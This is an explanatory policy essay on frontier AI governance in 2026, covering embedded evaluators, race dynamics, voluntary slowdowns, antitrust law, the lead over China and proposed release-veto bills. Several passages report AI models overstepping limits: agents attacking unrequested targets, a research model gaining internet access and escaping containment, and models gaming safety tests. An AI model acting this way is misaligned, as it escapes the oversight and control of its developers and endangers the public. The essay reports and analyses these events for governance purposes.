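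The Accord may also have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Altman's pledge of 12 September. The company could then keep to the Accord and hope that people forget the pledge. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord, which he thinks they plausibly do, and did not mention the pledge.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

The Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. Unusually good evidence about what can go wrong with this arrangement comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the most polluting factories had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own private auditor.

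The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), reports a two-year experiment on 473 factories. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. They made several changes at once:

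- they assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers returned to some of the factories and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' own measurements showed that 59% did. The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so a few dishonest firms cannot fully explain the old arrangement's bad results.

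Factories under the new arrangement also cut their pollution compared with the others, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely factories differ from one another). The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate figures.

The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much as either. But the experiment is strong evidence that the same auditors will report truthfully or falsely depending on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work.

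### How independent are AI evaluators?

AI companies choose their own evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. Anthropic picked METR, and OpenAI picked its four assessors. Each person Transluce sends also needs OpenAI's approval, though OpenAI may screen only for matters such as security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. One important difference is that METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI.

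Refusing a fee solves only part of the problem, because these organisations also need access to the company. An evaluator that lost its place inside Anthropic would lose the information that makes its reports worth reading. That gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company, much as an auditor in Gujarat had a reason to please a paying client.

Gyges believes METR is too close to Anthropic to be a check on it at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also gets free use of models, which is worth money.

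METR's funding is part of the complaint. Its recent grants include $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety work. Coefficient's main backers have invested in Anthropic, where its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

Some of the criticism is political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. The links are real and hard to avoid at present, because few people outside that network have spent years studying how AI might escape human control.

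METR's November reports are some evidence against the conclusion Gyges reached in September. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to tell the public that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold, or that the company had removed most of the best evidence. Gyges's complaint about staff numbers has held up better. METR had about 35 employees and used fewer than three full-time people to assess one of the most important questions about Anthropic.

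Many evaluators want stricter terms themselves. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and METR's Charles Foster, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September. They asked companies to

- use evaluators that they don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and that keep full editorial control;
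- admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements;
- allow direct contact with the board, and redact only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including through funding that would survive an unflattering report;
- grant the access that senior employees have when they do similar work.

By the standards of this list, Anthropic's terms are fairly good. OpenAI's fall well short on access, and their ban on publishing anything about internal models is hard to reconcile with the condition on redactions. Both companies have let in several organisations. Neither has set up secure funding for evaluators, though that is probably someone else's job.

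The letter doesn't ask companies to give up choosing their evaluators, though removing that choice was central to the Gujarat experiment. An independent body could assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on the companies. Random assignment would be awkward because only a handful of organisations are qualified, and each new team would need time to learn how a company works. Requiring evaluators to rotate every year or two, on a schedule the company can't change, would have some of the same effect.

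Measurement is a harder problem. Gujarat had a legal limit and an instrument that could show whether a chimney exceeded it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and a model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to game such tests. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the related point that an evaluator can have full access and still have to guess.

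If experts have to rely on judgement, it becomes more important for others to see their evidence, and the redactions at Anthropic made that harder. The companies could copy Gujarat's repeat measurements without waiting for the science to mature. A second team, chosen by someone other than the company, could review a sample of METR's unredacted data and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusions. Competitors would learn nothing new, and Byrne's committee would have more reason to trust the report.

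Gujarat's factories also had a regulator that could punish them once it knew the truth. METR can tell the public that a model looks dangerous, and Transluce can tell a committee of OpenAI's board, but neither can order the company to stop. The board could order it to stop, but it would have to be willing to let competitors move ahead.

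## Would companies slow down if their rivals had to as well?

A board would find it easier to halt a dangerous project if its competitors had to halt theirs too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

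### A race between two companies

The employees were describing what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose companies A and B each choose to develop AI quickly or slowly. The payoffs below are invented, and the first number in each cell is A's.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by going fast and only 3 by slowing down. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and nothing by slowing down. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Promising to slow down doesn't help, because each still gains by breaking the promise.

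Now suppose that going fast lowers a company's payoff by p, perhaps because of a fine, lost customers or worried staff leaving. A fast company then gets 4 − p against a slow rival and 2 − p against a fast one.

- If p is below 1, going fast is still better whatever the rival does.
- If p is between 1 and 2, a company does better by slowing if its rival slows, and by going fast if its rival goes fast.
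- If p is above 2, slowing is always better.

In the middle range, each company wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on trust. If A thinks there is a probability t that B will slow down, A expects 3t from slowing and 2 + 2t − p from going fast. It slows down when:

t > 2 − p

A has to be more than 50% sure that B will slow down if p is 1.5, and more than 80% sure if p is 1.2. If each company can check on the other, a promise that "we will slow down if you do" is enough here, without a penalty heavy enough to force a company to slow down while its rival races. Embedded evaluators matter to a slowdown mainly because they could raise t.

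The payoffs would change if executives feared a disaster. A company that expected two fast developers to cause a catastrophe might value that outcome at −1 instead of 2. It would then slow down even if its rival didn't, because the payoff of 0 for slowing alone is better than −1. But if the rival could cause the same catastrophe by itself, slowing alone may not protect the company. That payoff would then fall below 0 too, and developing fast may again be the better choice. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its pledge to pause.

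Real companies also start from different positions. The leader would prefer a rule that slows everyone equally, because it preserves the existing order, while the others would prefer one that restricts only the most advanced models, because it lets them catch up. Two companies could therefore both want a slowdown and still fail to agree on the rule.

### Sanctions for those who promise

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a more detailed model of this race to examine whether voluntary pledges, with sanctions for those who break them, would work better than punishing all risky development.

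In the model, pairs of developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at normal speed, while an unsafe one pays nothing and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast. The first to finish takes the prize, and they share it if they tie. But an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

If the chance of disaster is 60%, the formulas give two safe developers a payoff of about 51 each per round, and two unsafe developers about 31 each. When one is safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe one gets about 61 and the safe one about 1. This is the same dilemma as in the small game.

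The dilemma disappears at very low and very high risks. Where s is the speed of an unsafe developer, Han and colleagues place the troublesome range between these two probabilities of disaster:

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the range runs from 33% to 78%. Below 33%, the developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Above 78%, they tend to start developing safely without any help. Within the range, they would be better off developing safely but drift towards unsafe development, because the model's 100 players tend to copy whoever is earning more.

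Han and colleagues then let each pair agree in advance to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and players can follow one of five strategies:

- commit, keep the promise, and punish a partner who cheats;
- commit and keep the promise, but never punish;
- commit and cheat;
- refuse to commit, and develop unsafely;
- refuse to commit, but develop safely anyway.

A punishment slows the cheater down, and it also slows the punisher. Nobody may punish a player who refused to commit.

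When the risk is low, the open refusers do best. At the lower end of the troublesome range, the players who commit and punish take over because they are careful only with partners who have made the same commitment. They race against everyone else, so a refuser gains no advantage over them. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheater, some cheaters survive. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes cheaters, although weaker sanctions produce less safety.

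The model supports conditional promises with real penalties for breaking them. Its case for leaving alone developers that refuse to promise is less convincing for frontier AI, because a disaster in the model hurts only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster would also hurt the public, the public would want precautions at risks well below 33%. Players in the model also know when a partner has cheated, but AI companies often would not. Each race has only two developers, so no third can overtake a pair that agrees to be careful. Han and colleagues left commitments among larger groups to future work.

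### What the companies endorsed in September 2026

Amodei gave two reasons for his call to slow down on 12 September. AI had begun to speed up its own development drastically since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, he wrote, if researchers used the time to make models safer. (He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much.)

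His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The heads of three rivals replied the same day, and Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, and Berkowitz reproduce what they wrote.

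| Company | What it promised | What it only endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | Evaluators with access close to an employee's | Joint limits on speed; an international agreement |
| OpenAI (Sam Altman) | The same kind of evaluators | The need to "pace the frontier" |
| SpaceXAI (Elon Musk) | Nothing | The essay in general ("Dario is right") |
| Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) | Nothing | The essay's direction, with details still to work out |

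None of the four companies promised to slow down by any amount, though their endorsements suggest that they would all prefer a slower race. Every player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers both going slow (3 each) to both going fast (2 each), but would still go fast if nothing else changed. A company that said it wanted a joint slowdown gave its rivals no new reason to trust it.

President Trump rejected the idea almost at once. On 13 September he said at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). The next day he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. This was a serious setback for Amodei's second step, which needed government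 support. The Accord Trump obtained two weeks later covers controls and auditors but does not set a pace for development.

David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wanted them to stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). His challenge was partly fair, since no law stopped any of the four from slowing down separately. But in the small game, it amounts to asking each company to accept 0 while its rival takes 4. A company can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse that. The challenge is a better test of sincerity for smaller steps, which a company could take alone without losing much.

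### What companies did alone

OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning on 18 August, weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

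OpenAI cut training off from the live internet before resuming it. The company says its strongest models now continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to make them, because another escape could have brought lawsuits, new regulation or an attack on its own systems.

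Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of a frontier model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, though it also served Anthropic's commercial interests.

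Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to interrupt the cycle of using each new model immediately to build a better one. Amodei recommended that legislators require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own and says it would accept a wait about four to six times as long if the law also bound its rivals. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much difference rivals make, but it is rough because recommending a long wait to Congress has little effect on a company until Congress acts.

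In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if it applied throughout Anthropic's period of rapid progress (Lifland, 2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with a lot of uncertainty, and the figures for the longer wait assume that it covers every small improvement in a model from January 2027.

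The six-week delay in pretraining was much less effective in Lifland's model, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the eventual training run starts from a better design.

Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He and Lifland could both be right, because a delay can use up much of one company's lead while giving everyone else only a few extra days. This is an argument for a joint slowdown, which would gain more time without any company losing its place.

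In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, compared Anthropic to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from an extremely dangerous model, in which case waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days.

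Two companies slowed down within four months without waiting for their rivals, which disproves the claim that no company will slow down unilaterally. Nothing either company did in 2026 contradicts the narrower claim that no company will slow down alone for long enough to lose its position. Anthropic had said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that was missing, in a remark quoted in Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's essay.

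One company acting alone could still change what its rivals do. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the small game, this would raise p, because a company without the practice would lose staff. Altman promised to admit evaluators about two and a half hours after Amodei did, which is consistent with this theory, though OpenAI later gave them less access than Anthropic did.

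Amodei admits that a leading company has more of this kind of influence but also speeds up the field by being ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic could set an example from second place. He thinks Anthropic draws other companies into the race to build superintelligence by taking part in it, and he considers even the industry's best safety practices woefully inadequate.

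### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers usually benefit when companies race to improve their products, so a court may see little difference between an agreement to improve them more slowly and an agreement to raise prices. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had just raised as a possibility.

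A good motive is not enough to defend an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Courts have good reason to be suspicious, because an agreement to hold back technology can also make people less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution.

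The law allows a company to slow down by itself, even if it hopes that others will follow. Sacks's suggestion was therefore clearly legal, but Amodei's second step might not be, so he asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold certain conversations about safety. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), governments need only permit these conversations, not take part in them.

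Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, its head of policy, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, seeking triple damages and an injunction.

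*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They argue that asking for a waiver showed the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one showed intent. They don't claim that the companies' fears about safety are fake.

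The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because the executives endorsed a slowdown in general without settling how much anyone would slow down. Lehane's statement may help the plaintiffs more, depending on what the three companies discussed. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation. Lawyers will probably tell executives to say less to one another, which would make it harder for the companies to build the trust that a conditional promise requires.

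Some critics think the companies deserve the suspicion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, sees them as a cartel. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration accused them of "moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a way to organise safety talks in the meantime. Karpf doubts that the industry should set its own pace, but agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained race for customers and investors is dangerous.

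The leaders would gain from a slowdown because they could keep selling their current models and spend less on the next ones, without fearing that a rival was about to overtake them. But smaller companies usually benefit when their larger competitors hold back, because they can win customers with a better product. A developer like Cohere should therefore welcome a voluntary slowdown by the four leaders. It has more to fear from a law that makes every developer pay for precautions that the leaders can easily afford.

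Companies could cooperate in ways that carry less legal risk. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, sets out four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and identifies antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

| Version | Who decides that companies should pause | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company, under pressure from the public | Low, if each really decides alone |
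| Joint agreement | The companies, under conditions they settle together | High |
| Shared auditor | One auditor that tests several companies' models | Uncertain: the companies need not share plans, but they still agree to stop together |
| Legal duty | The legislature | Low |

(The last column is an inference from general antitrust principles.)

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Companies can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, though a favourable answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. American law also limits the damages that plaintiffs can win over joint research projects that companies have registered with the government, and this limit might cover shared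 work on safety tests.

Regulators could also publish guidance about what they will allow. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic had asked for this before, and that people inside the companies worried about attracting antitrust scrutiny. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

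Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share test results, warnings about attacks and methods of containment, since none of these limits competition much. But a legislature would have to require or clearly authorise an agreed speed limit before companies could be confident it was legal. Even then, an American waiver would not protect them elsewhere. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only standards agreed between competitors that it informally protects are those on environmental sustainability.

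### How long could a slowdown last before others caught up?

A deal among American companies would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei accepted that this limits how far democracies can slow down, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead.

Suppose, as an invented example, that American companies lead Chinese developers by six months. If the Americans stop completely and the Chinese developers continue at full speed, the gap closes after six months. If the Americans halve their speed instead, it closes after a year, during which they do six months' worth of work. Either way, they delay their work by six months. As long as Chinese developers keep the same pace, the Americans can't delay by more than their lead without falling behind, however they spread the delay out.

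The lead is hard to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

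Both comparisons leave out the stronger models that the leading companies have not released, so the true lead is probably longer than three to seven months. It may still be shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

Two things could extend the time available. The first is that Chinese developers' progress may depend partly on studying American products and publications. If the Americans halved their speed and the Chinese slowed by a quarter as a result, a six-month lead would last two years, and the Americans would gain a year. The simple argument from China assumes this effect is zero, but nobody knows how large it is.

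China also has fewer advanced chips. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. A developer with far less computing power might stay close behind the leaders but struggle to overtake them. Amodei wants to keep American controls on chip exports for this reason, and Mowshowitz supports three bills that Amodei recommends for restraining China.

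The same policy makes an agreement with China harder to reach. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, so Chinese officials are unlikely to see a slowdown it proposes as neutral. Chinese state media called the idea a strategy of containment, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). Trump thought a slowdown would benefit China, and European governments said halting AI was not an option.

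Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping on 24 September, and Altman suggested that the two could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Forlini (2026) reported beforehand, in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, that experts did not expect a deal and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". The White House did take steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline would not limit how fast either country develops AI, but it could give each some practice in telling the other about failures. Neither could trust a promise to slow down without much more information than it has now.

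Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, so a slowdown confined to the United States can't be enough. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. Under his plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would use up part of the lead for a chance of agreement. Whether that is wise depends on how likely China is to respond, and its public statements so far have not been very encouraging.

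Open-weight models also complicate a slowdown, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. In cybersecurity, they trail the best closed models by about half a year, which gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the closed models before anyone can download one of similar ability. If the leading companies slow down and open-weight developers don't, defenders have less time. Pausing only a model's general release, as Anthropic did in November, avoids some of this loss if the company still lets trusted defenders use the model.

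## Would government power to block a release change more, and do companies support it?

Anthropic's November pause is voluntary and covers only its own models. A government with a release veto could hold back every company's models until they met conditions the companies had not set. By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted three bills that would create this power and a fourth that would ban the most advanced systems.

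Frontier AI companies have been calling for regulation since 2023, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the first serious American bill. Anthropic gave that bill lukewarm support and later circulated its own draft, which included a government veto over releases that would be hard to use.

### How a veto changes the calculation

If a government can veto releases, no company, careful or careless, can sell a model that the government rejects, so they all have to do safety work to earn revenue.

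Let R be what a release is worth to a company, and s the cost of the safety work. If the work raises the chance of approval from b to a, the company gains by doing it when:

(a − b) × R > s

A veto's effect on safety work depends heavily on how good the tests are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 1,000 and s is 50. If the work raises the chance of approval from 30% to 90%, it is worth 600 and the company will do it. If the testers can barely tell a safe model from a dangerous one, the work might raise the chance only from 60% to 62%. That is worth 20, so the company will skip the work and hope for approval anyway. Making the regulator stricter doesn't fix this. If the work then raised the chance from 2% to 4%, it would still be worth only 20.

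When the tests are good, the incentive is far stronger than any fine in the state laws. If a new model would raise Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by a tenth, a four-hour delay would cost it as much as New York's maximum penalty.

Drug regulation shows that a government veto can prevent harm, and that harm can still come from uses the veto doesn't cover. In 1960 an American company asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with these defects, but only 17 in the United States. Kelsey could withhold approval without proving that thalidomide was dangerous, because the company had to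 show that it was safe. Some of the American cases happened because the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for experimental use, which the law of the time hardly controlled.

### The bills before Congress

Three of the four bills have a similar structure, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under these bills, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The fourth, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

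| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside each company | Approval isn't available for a banned system |
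| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Congress, in advance |
| On what evidence | Outside evaluations, with no binding federal safety standard | Outside evaluations | Tests against standards the government sets | Whether a system fits the definition |
| At what stage | When the government finds a model dangerous | Before any release | Before internal use or release | Before anyone builds it |
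| What a company risks | A blocked model | No release without approval | A blocked release, civil penalties and liability to third parties | A ban on the product |

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts differ most in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under FRONTIER, a company can go ahead unless the government steps in, so a slow or understaffed regulator lets models through. Under MONITOR, the company must wait for approval, so a slow or understaffed one delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. MONITOR would therefore give companies a strong reason to lobby for a bigger budget for their regulator, which industries seldom do.

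The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The act's sponsors also promise "targeted emergency authority" for immediate dangers (office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the rest would take 18 months to do so.

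In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute told Senate leaders that any federal law should, at a minimum, include binding safety standards set by the government, require independent audits, and let states go further. The SAFE AI Act would meet all three conditions, but FRONTIER would not meet the first.

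The Sanders bill works differently, because no amount of safety work would earn approval for a banned system. Companies would therefore have no reason to make such a system safer, though they would also have no commercial reason to build one. The bill's effect would depend on how it defines a banned system. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that the bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits and would pause advanced development. It argues that the ban would cover models already in use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

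None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with its text listed by Targeted News Service on 2 December, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but they would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves.

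His administration has nevertheless already used something like a veto. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, cites Anthropic's Fable 5 model as a case where the government blocked first and argued later. He thinks that by improvising, the government damaged relations with allies and made American technology look unreliable.

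### Where a veto could fail

A company that can't sell a model may still use it internally, a gap much like the one that let thalidomide reach American patients. If the model speeds up research, the company loses revenue but can still keep up with competitors. It could even gain by waiting, because it could use its best model to build the next one while competitors had no access to it. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by requiring tests before internal use. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have let the Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group. But a regulator can police internal use only if it knows when that use begins, which is a good reason to keep evaluators inside the company. Even with evaluators there, an AI agent could escape during training, before anyone had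 asked for permission to use it.

A veto would also put more pressure on testers. If one report can delay billions of dollars in sales, the company has a strong incentive to press for a favourable one, and auditors in Gujarat tended to give favourable reports when the factories they inspected chose and paid them. The company's own staff would face more pressure too. In the earlier calculation about thresholds, a veto increases D, the company's loss from admitting that a model is dangerous, so a regulator that relied on the company's own tests might learn less than it does now.

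Government testers would avoid the commercial pressure. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law relied on private assessors. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) suggested that a government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess. OpenAI's plan did include a condition on federal purchases, which is weaker than a power to block releases. The institute warned that this condition would bind companies only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. A release veto would have the same problem on a larger scale.

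Aviation, Amodei's preferred model for AI regulation, shows what can happen when a regulator knows less than the firm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing also misled the agency about flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had the power to reverse its approval, and it grounded the aircraft for 20 months at enormous cost to Boeing, but only after the second crash. Aviation regulators also had decades of accident data and well-understood physics, which an AI regulator would lack. Some AI accidents might not leave time to reconsider an approval.

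Officials can also misuse a veto. An administration could hold up a company's model because of a political quarrel, or approve a dangerous one to get ahead of China. Anthropic, which the Department of War has designated a supply-chain risk, has more reason than most companies to worry about a politically motivated delay. But the administration can already press companies informally, without a statute or published criteria. A law with clear grounds for blocking a release and a quick appeal might protect companies better than the current arrangement does.

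The best-known objection is regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. If approval cost $20 million per model, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its annual revenue, at the recent rate, to get one model approved, while a start-up with annual sales of $100 million would spend 20%.

The federal bills partly avoid this by covering few companies. The July version of FRONTIER applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and placed heavier duties on developers that spent more, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A company training at that scale has already spent far more than $20 million. The objection is stronger for developers that release their weights, such as Mistral. Nobody can recall those models once they are released,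 so a regulator would probably demand more proof before approving one, and companies that sell access to closed models would benefit.

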